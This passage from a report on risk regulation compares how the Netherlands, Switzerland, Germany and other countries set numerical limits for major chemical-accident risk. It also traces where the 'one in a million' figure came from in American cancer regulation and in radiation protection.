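Dutch experts had earlier reached different numbers. In 1972 Buschmann, a consultant at the social affairs ministry, took the accepted flood probability of 10⁻⁴ per year, assumed that a flood would kill one inhabitant in a thousand, and concluded that an annual risk of 10⁻⁷ was negligible. Three years later Van Trier told a safety congress in Amsterdam that 10⁻⁶ was a generally accepted figure for voluntary risks and that the figure for involuntary risks should be a thousand times lower, at 10⁻⁹. Both men were looking for a risk comparable to that of natural disasters, but their answers differed by a factor of 100. The eventual limit of 10⁻⁶ was ten times higher than Buschmann's figure.

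According to Jongejan, the government originally based the strictness of its criteria on an evaluation of what it would have to spend and how much safety it would gain. He also traces the popularity of 10⁻⁶ to American cancer research, which needed a figure for negligible risk. The one-percent argument is a reasonable defence of the limit but probably does not fully explain why the government chose it.

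### What a contour does to a building permit

The decree limits location-based risk, which suits planning because it does not depend on who lives at a site. The government had earlier called this measure "individual risk", but the decree's drafters dropped that name as misleading for the same reason.

The 10⁻⁶ contour around a plant restricts both the plant and nearby housing. The licensing authority must refuse a permit for a new plant if the contour would include existing homes, or homes that the zoning plan already allows, and further precautions by the operator could not shrink it enough to exclude them. When a municipality draws up a new zoning plan, it may not allow homes inside the contour. These duties fall on the authorities rather than directly on the operator.

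The limit is absolute only for "vulnerable" buildings, which include schools, hospitals, most homes, and offices or hotels with more than 1,500 square metres of floor space. For "less vulnerable" ones, such as small offices, shops, sports halls and swimming pools, 10⁻⁶ is a guide value, and an authority may depart from it if it states weighty reasons. Scattered houses, at most two per hectare, also count as less vulnerable, so a family in an isolated farmhouse does not have the same guarantee as a family on a housing estate. This is hard to reconcile with equal protection for everyone.

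For more than 90% of the sites the decree covered, including most LPG stations, officials did not have to calculate the risk. They could read a safe distance from a table that the ministry had based on standard risk analyses. Large chemical plants and other unusual cases required a full analysis.

The limit also applies to each plant separately. If three plants each exposed the same house to a risk of 0.9 in a million per year, all three would comply, even though the residents' total risk would be 2.7 in a million. The drafters thought a combined limit was technically possible but too hard to administer and enforce, and they let authorities consider the total case by case. The same problem had come up in radiation policy. Vaas, Blaauboer and Leenhouts (1990) examined a maximum of one in a million per year for any single source and found that the most exposed groups faced a risk of 5 to 6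 in a million from all sources together. A phosphorus plant, the phosphate fertilizer industry and the gas mantles used in lamps each exceeded the maximum on their own.

The calculation counts only deaths that follow directly from an accident, in practice those within two or three weeks, and excludes injuries. There was also a legal gap, because a municipality could not refuse a building permit that met the other requirements if an old zoning plan allowed houses inside the contour. In 85% of the municipalities that researchers examined, about half of the zoning plans were out of date.

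A fixed contour gives operators little reason to do better than the law requires. Dutch policy includes a principle much like the British one, that risk should be as low as reasonably achievable, but Jongejan found that it was hard to apply beyond the legal limits. If an operator pays to make a plant safer, its contour shrinks and the municipality can build closer, which brings neighbours who complain about noise and smoke. In 2005, for example, the LPG industry agreed to put a heat-resistant coating on its tanker trucks. The coating made an explosion less likely and moved the contours inwards, which gave some municipalities more building land at no cost to them.

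### Plants that were already there

Many homes stood inside a 10⁻⁶ contour when the decree took effect. Where the risk was above 10⁻⁵ per year, the authorities had three years to bring it below that level. They had until 1 January 2010 to reduce the risk to 10⁻⁶. Until then, a plant whose neighbours faced a risk between the two levels could expand only if that risk did not rise.

According to the decree's explanatory note in Staatsblad, measures at the plant came first. If these were not enough, the authority had to decide whether keeping the plant justified buying the houses or, if the owners refused, expropriating them. The minister could give an area more time or accept its existing risk, but only if the risk was no higher than 10⁻⁵, the operator had done everything reasonable, and an important interest was at stake. Existing buildings in the less vulnerable category had no deadline, because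 the government judged the cost disproportionate.

The government budgeted €188 million for these problems up to 2010, including €140 million for railway yards. Regular chlorine transport by rail ended in 2006, after the government paid the chemical company Akzo Nobel €65 million to relocate its chlorine production.

Because the legal limit applies to a calculated risk, a new calculation method adopted by the ministry can move a contour outwards over existing houses even though nothing at the plant has changed. The decree gave authorities three years to correct a newly discovered risk above 10⁻⁵ and five years to correct one above 10⁻⁶.

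In 2013 the government extended the approach to the transport of dangerous goods. Staatsblad (2013) defines a distance from designated roads, waterways and railways at which the location-based risk may be at most 10⁻⁶ per year.

### A line that officials may cross

For group risk, the Dutch use the line F = 10⁻³/N². Accidents with ten or more deaths should occur at most 10⁻⁵ times per year, those with 100 or more at most 10⁻⁷, and those with 1,000 or more at most 10⁻⁹. The slope of −2 reflects an aversion to large accidents.

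These figures are "orientation values". The decree's drafters left them non-binding because it is difficult to establish whether a zoning plan complies, since a plan permits buildings without fixing how many people will be in them. The decree instead required authorities to calculate the group risk, compare it with the line and justify their decision. They had to report how many people were in the area, what could reduce the risk, how well the emergency services could respond and whether people could get themselves to safety, and to ask the regional fire service for advice. According to TU Delft, the duty to justify the risk applied even below the line.

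The example plant from earlier in this report exposes each neighbour to a risk of 10⁻⁶ per year, which is just within the limit if the neighbours never leave home. But accidents with ten or more deaths have a frequency of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year, eleven times the orientation value, and the accident with 100 deaths is 100 times as frequent as the orientation value for an accident of that size. The plant easily meets the British criterion. Because the orientation value is not binding, a Dutch authority could also permit the plant if it explained why.

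InfoMil's *Externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (2005), an official guide to the decree, says the decree aims to guarantee a minimum level of protection to groups as well as individuals. But the decree did not guarantee groups a minimum, because an authority could accept any level of group risk if it had good enough reasons. The group risk calculation could also understate the danger, because it left out people in passing traffic and the plant's own workers.

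The government drew up the line for LPG stations, which are fairly similar to one another, and later applied it to all major chemical sites. A former senior official told Jongejan that politicians thought they could not defend a more lenient line for other industries. An attempt to apply the line to airports failed. For the transport of dangerous goods, the government uses 10⁻²/N² for each kilometre of route.

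Jongejan considers a uniform line for group risk a mistake. He argues that individual limits exist for fairness, whereas group-risk criteria should help society spend its safety budget well. The same reduction in risk costs a refinery and a filling station very different amounts, so the best line for one is unlikely to be the best for the other. He acknowledges that this conclusion rests on a cost-benefit ethic. Someone who thinks a town beside a refinery deserves the same protection from disaster as a town beside a filling station would not accept it.

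### "Risk is more than just a number"

The sharpest Dutch criticism of numerical limits came from the government's scientific advisers. In 1991 the president of the Health Council asked a committee to examine the principles in *Premises for Risk Management*, which proposed assessing very different activities in the same way. The committee's final report, *Risk is more than just a number* (Health Council of the Netherlands, 1996), argued that the probability of death leaves out much of what people need to know. A serious accident can also destroy jobs and damage the economy, and these indirect effects are sometimes the most important part of the risk. The report also argued that people cannot judge a risk without considering the benefits of the activity and what else the money for safety could have bought.

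The committee wanted the method to depend on how long the risk would last, how large an area it would affect, how uncertain the science was and how important the activity was to society. It considered soundproofing houses along a railway a routine problem, for which a fixed standard may work well. It considered the future of Rotterdam's port and its industries a strategic problem, in which people disagree about what kind of country they want. For strategic problems, it recommended that the government bring the parties together and let them state which distribution of risks and benefits they considered just.

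Defenders of the limit can reply that it was meant to determine where a municipality may not build houses, not to settle such questions. For that purpose, a simple rule has advantages over a long consultation. Residents near a plant often have less time and expertise than the company, and they could lose protection if everything were negotiable. Before 2004, planners often failed to apply non-binding standards, which supports this reply.

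The decree also met part of the objection. It set a numerical limit for the risk at each location, but for group risk it required the kind of reasoning the committee had asked for. The government still wanted a more consistent approach to different risks, and in 2002 it asked for the scientific groundwork for a more rational risk policy. RIVM published this in 2003 as *Nuchter omgaan met risico's* ("dealing soberly with risks").

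### The rules since 2024

On 1 January 2024 the Environment and Planning Act replaced the decree, along with many other planning and environmental laws. The new rules keep the limit of 10⁻⁶ per year for homes and add a category of "very vulnerable" buildings, such as hospitals, primary schools and care homes, whose occupants cannot easily escape without help.

The rules for group risk changed more. Hazardous activities now have "attention areas" for fire, explosion and toxic clouds, where people indoors may not be safe without extra measures. A municipality must take group risk into account when it allows buildings there, and can require buildings that better withstand fire or blast. The national rules no longer contain the line 10⁻³/N², although municipalities may keep it in their own policies. Planners therefore look first at how far an accident's effects could reach, and less at its calculated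 frequency. Amendments to the new rules concern details, such as buildings beside tunnels and activities inside designated industrial risk areas.

### The same number in Britain and the Netherlands

Ale's *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005) compares the Dutch and British systems and warns that the same numerical limit can mean different things in each. A British operator whose neighbours face a risk of death below one in a million can still break the law by leaving out a reasonable precaution. A Dutch authority must refuse a permit that would put homes above that figure, however expensive the alternatives are.

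Ale was nevertheless surprised to find that land use and levels of risk were very similar in the two countries. This may be partly because HSE's advice on new housing is much stricter than its ceiling for the public. The advice is based on a chance of a dangerous dose of between one and ten in a million per year, which is close to the Dutch contour. British plants also tend to keep risk well below their ceiling because they have a duty to keep reducing it, while Dutch plants have less reason to reduce risk below their stricter limit.

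The comparison appeared a year after the Dutch decree took effect, when existing plants still had until 2010 to comply. The similarity must therefore have arisen largely under the older standards, before they became binding. Duijm adds that the Dutch criteria cover existing situations as well as new ones, while the British criteria for land use concern new development near existing plants. If the legal limit has since made the two countries differ, this should be clearest at old plants with houses close to the fence.

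## How Switzerland and Germany limit major accidents

When Swiss authorities assess a possible chemical accident, they consider how many people it could kill, how much water it could pollute, and how often it might happen. German planners work out how far the effects of a prescribed accident would reach, without estimating its frequency. Neither country's rules on chemical accidents set a legal limit on the risk at a particular address. The Netherlands has such a limit, and people there can look up the risk at an address and compare it with the limit.

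### From the Schweizerhalle fire to Article 7

On 1 November 1986 a chemical warehouse burned down at Schweizerhalle, near Basel. *The Major Accidents Ordinance takes shape* (2016), an article by the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment (FOEN), notes that the building was originally meant for machines and had no sprinklers. The firefighters' water washed pesticides into the Rhine, killing fish far downstream. The fire killed nobody, so it would not appear on an F-N curve.

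Swiss environmental law already contained an article on disasters, which parliament had added after a chemical plant near Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. But the article was too general to support specific requirements, and the cantons had no authorities to enforce them. A month after the fire, the government told parliament that the country needed an ordinance on major accidents. The government could draw on a German ordinance of 1980 and the European Community's Seveso Directive of 1982.

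The Major Accidents Ordinance came into force on 1 April 1991. It applies to smaller quantities of chemicals than the directive does, and it also covers the roads, railways and stretch of the Rhine that carry dangerous goods. It has covered high-pressure gas and oil pipelines since 2013. In a 2021 survey, 1,094 establishments and about 12,200 kilometres of transport routes fell under the ordinance, according to FOEN's *Major accident prevention*.

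Every operator has a basic duty under Article 3 to take all the safety measures that current technology offers and the business can afford. Kanton Luzern's guide for firms, *Massnahmenplanung Störfallvorsorge*, adds that operators must always follow the recognized technical rules, but that these are often not enough.

In droit-bilingue.ch's translation of the *Ordinance of 27 February 1991 on Protection against Major Accidents* (1991), Article 7 requires the authority to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An accident must be less likely the more harm it could do, and the more the need for protection outweighs private and public interests in the activity. The article does not specify how fast the permitted likelihood should fall as the harm grows, so criterion lines with slopes of −1 and −2 would both satisfy it.

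FOEN filled this gap with assessment criteria for plants in 1996 and for transport routes in 2001. *Beurteilungskriterien zur Störfallverordnung (StFV)* (Hösli, Gerber and colleagues, 2018) merged and revised them. The criteria are guidance rather than law. Authorities can assume they are applying the law correctly if they follow the criteria, but they may choose another lawful solution instead.

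### Two reports and a curve

A plant's operator first submits a summary report. It describes the site and its surroundings, lists the dangerous substances and safety measures, and estimates how much harm an accident could do. Accident frequency is not considered at this stage. If the authority agrees that severe harm is not to be expected, the assessment ends there. Hösli and colleagues define severe harm as follows:

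| Type of harm | Severe from |
|---|---|
| Deaths among the public | 10 people |
| Injuries among the public | 100 people |
| Polluted rivers and lakes | 1 million cubic metres, or 1 square kilometre |
| Loss of drinking water from groundwater | 10,000 person-months (people affected × months) |
| Infertile soil | 0.02 square kilometre-years (area × years) |

Deaths count if they occur within 30 days of the accident. The count includes visitors to the site, such as skaters at an ice rink or swimmers at a pool, but not staff or contractors. Authorities consider injuries and soil damage only in special cases, for example when a substance injures people at doses far below the lethal dose.

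If severe harm is possible, the authority orders a risk report, in which the operator must also estimate how often accidents would occur. The result is an F-N curve whose horizontal axis shows an "accident value" instead of the number of deaths. For N deaths this value is 0.3 × log₁₀ N, which gives 0.3 for ten deaths, 0.6 for 100 and 0.9 for 1,000.

Similar formulas convert the other types of harm to the same scale. HSE had hoped to express all the harm from an accident in money, but found no agreed way to do it. The Swiss scale instead fixes equivalents, such as ten deaths to one square kilometre of water covered in oil. These equivalents are value judgements that someone could reasonably reject. Their influence is limited because the authority assesses a separate curve for each type of harm and does not add the curves up. As a result, a plant that threatens both a town and a river could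 pass for each type of harm, even if the combined harm would seem too great.

The scale ends at 1, which corresponds to about 2,150 deaths. Hösli and colleagues consider the acceptability of larger accidents partly a political question and leave it to broadly based working groups led by FOEN. An accident with a frequency below 10⁻¹¹ per year counts as acceptable, and the operator need not report it. That is one accident in 100 billion years, about seven times the age of the universe, and it is doubtful that anyone can estimate a frequency that low.

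### What happens between the lines

Two lines divide the graph into three zones. The 2018 criteria draw these lines but give no equation for them. If the whole curve lies below the lower line, the risk is acceptable and the assessment ends. If any part of the curve lies above the upper line, the risk is unacceptable and the operator must reduce it. The authority normally asks the operator to propose measures. If these do not reduce the risk enough, the authority can restrict the activity or, as a last resort, ban it.

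The example plant, whose accidents could kill 10 or 100 of its neighbours, would need a risk report. Its accidents with ten or more deaths have a combined frequency of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year. This is above the top of the Swiss graph, which stops at 10⁻⁴, so it must lie in the unacceptable zone.

When a plant's risk falls between the lines, the authority weighs the public's need for protection against the interests in the plant. Private interests include avoiding restrictions and the cost of further safety measures. Public interests include transport links, security of supply and the potential to develop the surrounding land. Hösli and colleagues say that neighbours need the same protection whether a plant is old or new. The interests in the plant can differ, because safety measures usually cost less in a new plant than in an existing one. If these interests outweigh the need for protection,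 the risk is acceptable.

This middle zone resembles Britain's tolerable range. However, a British operator must show that each further precaution would cost grossly more than it is worth, whereas a Swiss authority judges whether the activity matters enough to justify the remaining risk, with cost as only one consideration. The Swiss authority can therefore consider benefits that a comparison of costs and safety gains would miss, but its decisions are harder to predict because the criteria do not specify how much weight each interest should have.

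The weighing can also limit what nearby landowners may build. Omnilex, a legal database, quotes from a court judgment about new building land near a gas pipeline. The worst calculated accident had a value of 0.57, or about 80 deaths, and the curve ran between the lines. Federal officials found that the pipeline's operator had already taken all proportionate measures, so the planners had to consider reducing the risk by changing their plans for the nearby land. The court accepted that leaving some of it unzoned for building would help.

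More such disputes are likely. FOEN's *Prevention of major accidents* predicts that risks will rise again as settlements grow around hazardous sites. New residents can worsen a plant's F-N curve even if nothing at the plant changes, because the same accident would kill more people.

### Roads and railways in 100-metre pieces

A railway has no single site, so the criteria express its risk per 100 metres of track. Analysts divide the line into segments with roughly uniform surroundings, traffic and safety measures. They then estimate how often an accident causing severe harm would occur on 100 metres of each segment.

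For transport routes, even the summary report takes frequency into account, using either a simplified, cautious version of the curve or the frequency of severe accidents alone. If that frequency is at least 5 × 10⁻⁶ per 100 metres per year, the authority orders a risk report. Below 5 × 10⁻⁸ it normally does not, and between the two figures it decides case by case.

Assessing short segments separately keeps the risk of a dangerous stretch through a town from being averaged out over a long, mostly rural line, but it does not limit the total risk of the network. Switzerland's 12,200 kilometres of routes contain about 122,000 segments of 100 metres. If all of them were just below the lower threshold, the country would have an accident with severe harm about every 160 years, and no segment would normally need a risk report. The actual frequency may be much lower.

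Chlorine has stricter rules because a leaking tank wagon could kill very many people in a city. Monitoring showed that the risk would keep growing as the towns along Lake Geneva grew and the railway carried more chlorine. In 2016 the federal railways, industry associations, four cantons and two federal offices agreed to reduce it. From 2019 the curve for chlorine could be no higher than the middle of the zone between the lines, and by 2025 it was to come as close as possible to the acceptable zone. In effect, the parties had weighed the interests once for the whole country rather than separately for each stretch of track.

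For water pollution from existing routes, by contrast, FOEN replaced the fixed lines of the 2001 criteria with a comparison of costs and benefits in 2018. On many stretches, operators could not meet the fixed lines at reasonable cost without giving up dangerous goods or moving the risk elsewhere. The new criteria set the damage at 750 francs per square metre of polluted surface water and 0.60 francs per litre of lost drinking water, the latter within the range of Swiss mineral water prices. Suppose a retention basin would prevent an accident that pollutes one square kilometre with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per year. Its benefit is 1,000,000 × 750 × 10⁻⁴, or 75,000 francs per year, and the operator must build it if its annual cost is no higher. In special cases, for example where the water supply has no substitute, the authority can require measures that cost up to three times their benefit.

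Hösli and colleagues acknowledge that a high risk to water can remain legal if nobody can reduce it at a justifiable cost. The upper line still applies to deaths.

### What the individual is owed

Neither the ordinance nor the act it is based on explains how to calculate whether a risk is acceptable. A court judgment quoted by Omnilex concludes that FOEN's criteria therefore carry great weight, and that under these criteria acceptability depends on collective risk. The court describes collective risk as the entire risk around a site, including the risk to groups of people who are there at different times.

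This suits the ordinance's purpose of preventing severe harm to the population and the environment. In another part of the pipeline case, the people at a campsite contributed most to the curve. A camper who stays for two weeks has a low individual risk over the year, but an accident on a full weekend in August could kill many campers at once.

This approach leaves a gap in protection where only a few people live near a plant. If a plant's only possible accident would kill one neighbour, on average once in 1,000 years, that neighbour's risk would be a thousand times the Dutch limit. Yet one death is not severe harm under the Swiss criteria, so the assessment would end with the summary report. The neighbour would have to rely on the operator's basic duty under Article 3.

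Swiss radiation law does set numerical limits that protect individuals. The *Radiological Protection Ordinance of 26 April 2017* (droit-bilingue.ch, 2017) bases the permitted dose on how often a failure is likely to occur. For failures expected more than once in ten years, the dose must stay within the constraints in the facility's licence. A single failure with an expected frequency between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 per year must not add a dose above those constraints. A separate rule covers rarer failures, down to 1 in 10,000 per year. These rules limit the dose from an accident rather than a person's yearly chance of death, so they cannot be compared directly with the Dutch contour.

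### German safety distances

German planning guidance does not use accident frequencies. Operators must use state-of-the-art safety technology, with the aim that even the worst accident poses a negligible risk outside the site. Duijm calls this a "zero-risk principle". Because operators cannot always contain an accident on their own land, planners also keep a distance between plants and homes, based on a typical accident rather than the worst one.

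Guidelines from Germany's commission on major accidents specified in 2005 an accident in which a pipe 25 millimetres wide breaks and leaves a hole of 490 square millimetres. Anything flammable ignites immediately, and the wind blows at three metres per second. The planner calculates how far away the heat, blast or gas would still exceed a set level. For toxic gas, this is the concentration that almost anyone could breathe for an hour without permanent injury or losing the ability to escape. The German thresholds therefore protect people from serious injury as well as death.

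If planners knew little about a future plant, they could read the distance from a table with four classes, from 200 metres for substances such as propane to 1,500 metres for chlorine. For a known plant, they calculated the distance from its actual equipment and safety measures. They could then assume a smaller hole, though the guidelines recommended one larger than 80 square millimetres. The guidelines did not apply to existing situations that had a permit.

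One argument for this approach is that frequency estimates are unreliable. Two competent analysts can reach very different figures for the same plant, so similar plants may be treated differently. Prescribing the hole size and wind speed leaves less to dispute. Another argument is that if operators owe the public the best available technology, they should not be able to avoid installing a safeguard by calculating that the accident it prevents is rare.

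But fixed assumptions do not remove all the uncertainty. Duijm found that Germany's threshold for heat was stricter than those of France and Italy, while its threshold for blast was the most lenient of the three. Either the experts disagreed about what injures people, or the German rules were inconsistent. The size of the hole also matters, because under the same pressure gas escapes about six times as fast through a hole of 490 square millimetres as through one of 80.

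A deeper objection is that the guidelines left out larger accidents, such as the collapse of a whole tank, the delayed explosion of a gas cloud, or a fire that bursts several containers at once. Duijm argues that analysing only representative accidents amounts to denying that larger ones can happen. Planners know that tanks can collapse, so the only good reason to plan for a broken pipe instead is that a collapse is much less likely. That is a judgement about probability, but the guidelines never quantify it, so nobody can check whether the omitted accidents are rare enough to ignore.

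Defenders of fixed distances can answer that land-use planning is only one layer of protection. European Commission guidelines from 2006 also say that planners need not use the worst case, which can instead inform emergency plans and checks on whether safeguards have made such an accident negligibly rare. This explains why the distances are shorter than the reach of the worst accident. But someone still has to judge probabilities, because nobody can call an accident negligibly rare without some idea of its frequency. A fixed distance also ignores societal risk, so a stadium 1,600 metres from a chlorine tank would comply with the table.

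Duijm proposes to make the hidden judgement explicit by having planners choose the accident with the longest reach among those with a frequency above about 10⁻⁵ per year. A gas cloud drifts in one direction and typically affects between a hundredth and a tenth of the area within its reach. The risk from that accident at any one spot would therefore be about 10⁻⁶ per year or less, close to the Dutch limit. The proposal keeps the simplicity of a single reference accident but requires a rough estimate of frequency.

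Some German authorities have also published work on such estimates. LfULG's *Erstellung quantitativer Risikoanalysen* (2009), from Saxony's environment office, includes a fault tree for a liquefied gas tank that workers fill 1,000 times a year, and gives certain human errors a probability of 1 in 1,000. Umweltbundesamt's *Tutorial Gefahrenanalyse und Störfallrisikobewertung* (2024), from the federal environment agency, introduces methods for assessing accident risks, describes the methods' limitations, and warns that they require extensive expertise and the help of specialists.

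France once based its planning on consequences too, but later added classes of probability. In the method Duijm describes, analysts assign each accident to one of five frequency classes, roughly a factor of ten apart. They can do this by judgement rather than calculation. Ten accidents in the rarest class count as one in the next class. Planners combine the total with the severity of the effects at each place. They can leave out some of the rarest accidents, but only if the plant has passive protection or a minimum number of reliable safeguards. In the most dangerous zones the state can buy out homes, and in somewhat safer ones it forbids new building. A separate table governs the plant's permit, and in Duijm's version it rules out any accident that would expose more than ten people to the most serious effects, however rare.

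## How far regulators agree on one in a million

Duijm compared the rules for chemical plants in seven European countries and regions. Only Britain, the Netherlands and Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, used an individual risk of 10⁻⁶ per year for the general population, although Duijm concluded that the seven agreed on that figure. France sorted accidents into broad classes by frequency, and Germany, Finland and Iceland had no figure for individual risk. Iceland kept homes 1,100 metres away from a large explosives store. Finland was drafting rules under which an operator could leave an accident out of the assessment only by showing that it could prevent the accident in every case.

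Britain, the Netherlands and Flanders also use the figure for different purposes. In the Netherlands it is a legal limit for homes, and in Britain it is the level below which the regulator usually stops asking for further risk reduction. Flanders applies it to residential areas with more than five homes. Flemish schools, hospitals and nursing homes have a limit of 10⁻⁷, while neighbouring businesses may face a risk of up to 10⁻⁵. All three give ordinary housing roughly the same level of protection.

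Environment Project 112, a Danish study from 1989, produced two different limits. It recommended a limit of 10⁻⁶ per year for the most exposed neighbour. It also offered a simpler method, in which analysts give points to each safety barrier between a fault and an accident. Each point represents a reduction in accident frequency by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. For a fault that occurs up to once a year and could kill a neighbour, the method required 14 points, which reduces the accident frequency to at most 10⁻⁷ per year. Duijm points out that this is stricter than the study's own numerical limit. But the points applied to each accident separately, so a plant with ten such possible accidents could have a combined frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year.

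In American food and environmental law, "one in a million" usually means the chance of getting cancer from a lifetime of exposure. Averaged over 70 years, that is 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ per year, about 70 times stricter than a limit of 10⁻⁶ per year. The difference in harm is even larger, because not every cancer is fatal and fatal cancers tend to kill later in life than accidents do. In 1977 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) estimated that a fatal accident at work shortens life by about 30 years, and a fatal cancer from radiation at work by about 10.

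### A lifetime figure for cancer

In 1958 the US Congress banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. It later made an exception for drugs given to farm animals, as long as no residue was found in the food. One of these drugs was diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic hormone that makes cattle grow faster. In 1971 researchers linked DES to vaginal cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy.

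In practice, "no residue" could only mean no detectable residue. Rodricks (2019), in *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington*, recalls that as a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) he thought this made no sense. The rules could allow more of a potent carcinogen than of a weak one because the potent one was harder to detect. Better instruments also made the rules stricter, whether or not the food had been dangerous.

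The FDA needed a level of risk to specify how sensitive a test should be, and it found one in a 1961 article by Mantel and Bryan of the National Cancer Institute. Kelly's *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991) traces the article to a food scare. Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a carcinogenic weedkiller turned up in cranberries, and the government asked the institute to help decide what levels of such substances were safe. Mantel and Bryan wanted to work out how many animals a safety test requires, which depends on what counts as safe. For the sake of discussion, they assumed a cancer risk of 1 in 100 million. When asked how he had chosen this number, Mantel said, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

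The FDA proposed the same number in 1973 but changed it to one in a million in its 1977 final rule. According to Rodricks, the agency's general counsel, Peter Barton Hutt, proposed the new figure after long discussions with scientists. Hutt's proposal also used a different method of extrapolating from animal experiments.

Animal experiments can typically detect only risks of about 1 in 10 or more, so analysts have to assume how quickly the risk falls at lower doses. The method in Hutt's proposal assumes a straight line, so if a certain dose causes cancer in 1 animal in 10, a dose 100,000 times smaller would cause it in 1 in a million. Mantel and Bryan assumed instead that sensitivity follows a bell curve, and that each tenfold cut in the dose moves the risk one standard deviation further into the tail. A risk of 1 in 10 lies 1.28 standard deviations from the middle, and a risk of 1 in 100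 million lies 5.61, so the dose must fall by a factor of 10 to the power 4.33, or about 21,000. The straight-line method with a limit of 1 in a million therefore permits only about a fifth of the dose that Mantel and Bryan's method permits at 1 in 100 million, even though its limit on risk is a hundred times higher.

The figure began as a specification for laboratory tests. *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) explains that a test had to be sensitive enough to detect any residue that would, under very cautious assumptions, carry a lifetime risk of one in a million. Kelly stresses that the FDA called this risk "essentially zero" and said it was not defining an acceptable level of residues. Kelly argues that treating the figure as the most risk people should accept is like deciding that a car moving at one mile per hour is practically standing still and then making that the speed limit.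 Rodricks remembers a less sharp distinction between a risk that is essentially zero and one that is acceptable, since Hutt called the corresponding dose simply "safe". But Rodricks regards the number as a policy choice rather than a scientific finding, and Kelly calls it arbitrary. The FDA asked for public comments on the number and received two.

The figure then spread to other agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dealt with carcinogens in air, water, soil and pesticides, and its staff contacted Rodricks because they worried that inconsistent methods would undermine the credibility of them all. When Kelly surveyed federal and state agencies in 1991, none of the officials whose agencies used 10⁻⁶ knew where it came from. One thought it was the chance of being hit by lightning, and another had assumed that one in a million "sounded like such a nice phrase".

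By then the EPA's rules for hazardous waste sites contained the figure, but only as the starting point for discussion within a range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. Kelly also cites a review of 132 federal decisions, which found that regulators in practice accepted a risk of around 10⁻⁴. New Jersey's policy for waste incinerators had a structure much like Britain's. Officials treated a risk below one in a million as negligible and a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable, and judged anything in between case by case. Kelly was a toxicology consultant who thought the country was spending far too much on cleaning up waste sites. Kelly's view of the cost is open to dispute, but the rules support the point that 10⁻⁶ was never a general American limit.

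Regulators come closest to agreeing on one in a million for food. According to Turner (2011), the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 allows no more than a one-in-a-million risk of cancer from pesticide residues. It makes sense to be stricter about food than about a factory, because a residue can reach the whole population. If 220 million people were exposed to a lifetime risk of one in a million, about 220 would get cancer over 70 years, or about three per year. If the risk were one in a million per year, about 220 would get cancer every year. The example plant from earlier in this report exposes only 3,000 people to a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, or about one death every 330 years.

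### A yearly figure for accidents

Chemical engineers started from the risk to their own workers. They measured it in deaths per 100 million hours of exposure, which is about the number of deaths expected among 1,000 people over their working lives. The British engineer Trevor Kletz observed that the rate in the chemical industry was about 3.5 and proposed that no single hazard should contribute more than about a tenth of that, or 0.4. For someone who works 2,500 hours a year, a rate of 0.4 is a risk of 10⁻⁵ per year. Gibson reports in *The Quantitative Measurement of Process Safety* that a division of the chemical company ICI then set a target of 2 for all process hazards together.

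The industry had no such record for the public, because its accidents had killed so few people outside the plants. In the 1970s, Gibson thought that a rate between 0.001 and 0.02 deaths per 100 million hours of exposure would cause little public concern, and he asked other engineers how to choose a figure. For someone exposed all year round, that is an annual risk of death between about 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. One in a million lies within this range, but Gibson gave no reason to prefer it.

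In its 1977 recommendations, the ICRP began with occupations known for high safety standards, in which at most 1 worker in 10,000 dies from work each year. It then considered everyday risks that people can do little to change and that governments regulate, such as the risk of using public transport. From these everyday risks it inferred that the public accepts about a tenth of the risk that workers do. It concluded that a risk of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per year would probably be acceptable to any member of the public.

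The ICRP's dose limit for the public, 5 millisieverts per year, allowed a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵ by the ICRP's own estimate of the harm from radiation. That is five times the top of the acceptable range. The ICRP kept the limit because it expected the average dose to be less than a tenth of it.

In the mid-1980s, Helsby and White's *Criteria for Use in the Assessment and Control of Major Hazards* reported a "general consensus of opinion" that people ignore a risk of 10⁻⁶ per year when making decisions. It cited the ICRP, Britain's National Radiological Protection Board, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution and a book by Lord Ashby. The ICRP had also considered risks up to ten times higher acceptable, but Helsby and White used only the lowest figure in its range.

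Britain's Royal Society took a similar view in its 1983 report on risk assessment. It thought few people would spend their own money to reduce a yearly risk of death already as low as 10⁻⁵, and even fewer at 10⁻⁶. HSE published its own lower level of 10⁻⁶ five years later.

### Whether the two figures are connected

Judging by the dates, the FDA's rule probably did not inspire the yearly figure. The FDA was still proposing 1 in 100 million in 1973 and issued its rule, with 1 in a million, only in 1977, the year of the ICRP's recommendations. Van Trier had already told a congress in Amsterdam in 1975 that 10⁻⁶ was generally accepted for voluntary risks. Helsby and White do not cite the FDA. A regulator adopting the FDA's standard would also have had to convert it from a lifetime risk to a yearly one, which gives about 10⁻⁸.

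Jongejan, however, attributes the popularity of 10⁻⁶ to American cancer research. An official who had heard that Americans considered a risk of one in a million negligible might have applied the figure to a year without noticing that it referred to a lifetime.

Specialists in both fields knew of each other's numbers by the mid-1980s. They discussed negligible risks at a workshop in Washington in May 1985, and Whipple (1987) published the papers in *De Minimis Risk*. According to a research note, *Military / radiation "acceptable risk" numbers* (2026), the volume mentions both the FDA's lifetime figure and the yearly figure used by Britain's radiological board, and notes that their units differ. The research note also quotes a chapter on the American radiation council, which treated 10⁻⁵ per year as acceptable and 10⁻⁷ as negligible. The council's choice of these values suggests that not everyone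 in radiation protection was simply copying 10⁻⁶.

The two figures were therefore probably chosen separately and happened to be the same round number. Each may still have helped the other become popular later, since an engineer who proposed one in a million in 1985 could expect the phrase to sound familiar.

### One in a million in other industries

The table compares limits from several industries. The last column converts them to a yearly risk, assuming a 70-year lifetime and a 45-year working life. A "floor" is a level below which the regulator usually asks for no further safety measures.

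| Activity | Figure | Who it protects | Status | Approximate risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants, Netherlands | 10⁻⁶ per year, death | A person always at the same spot | Legal limit for homes | 10⁻⁶ |
| Chemical plants, Britain | 10⁻⁶ per year, death | Anyone | Floor | 10⁻⁶ |
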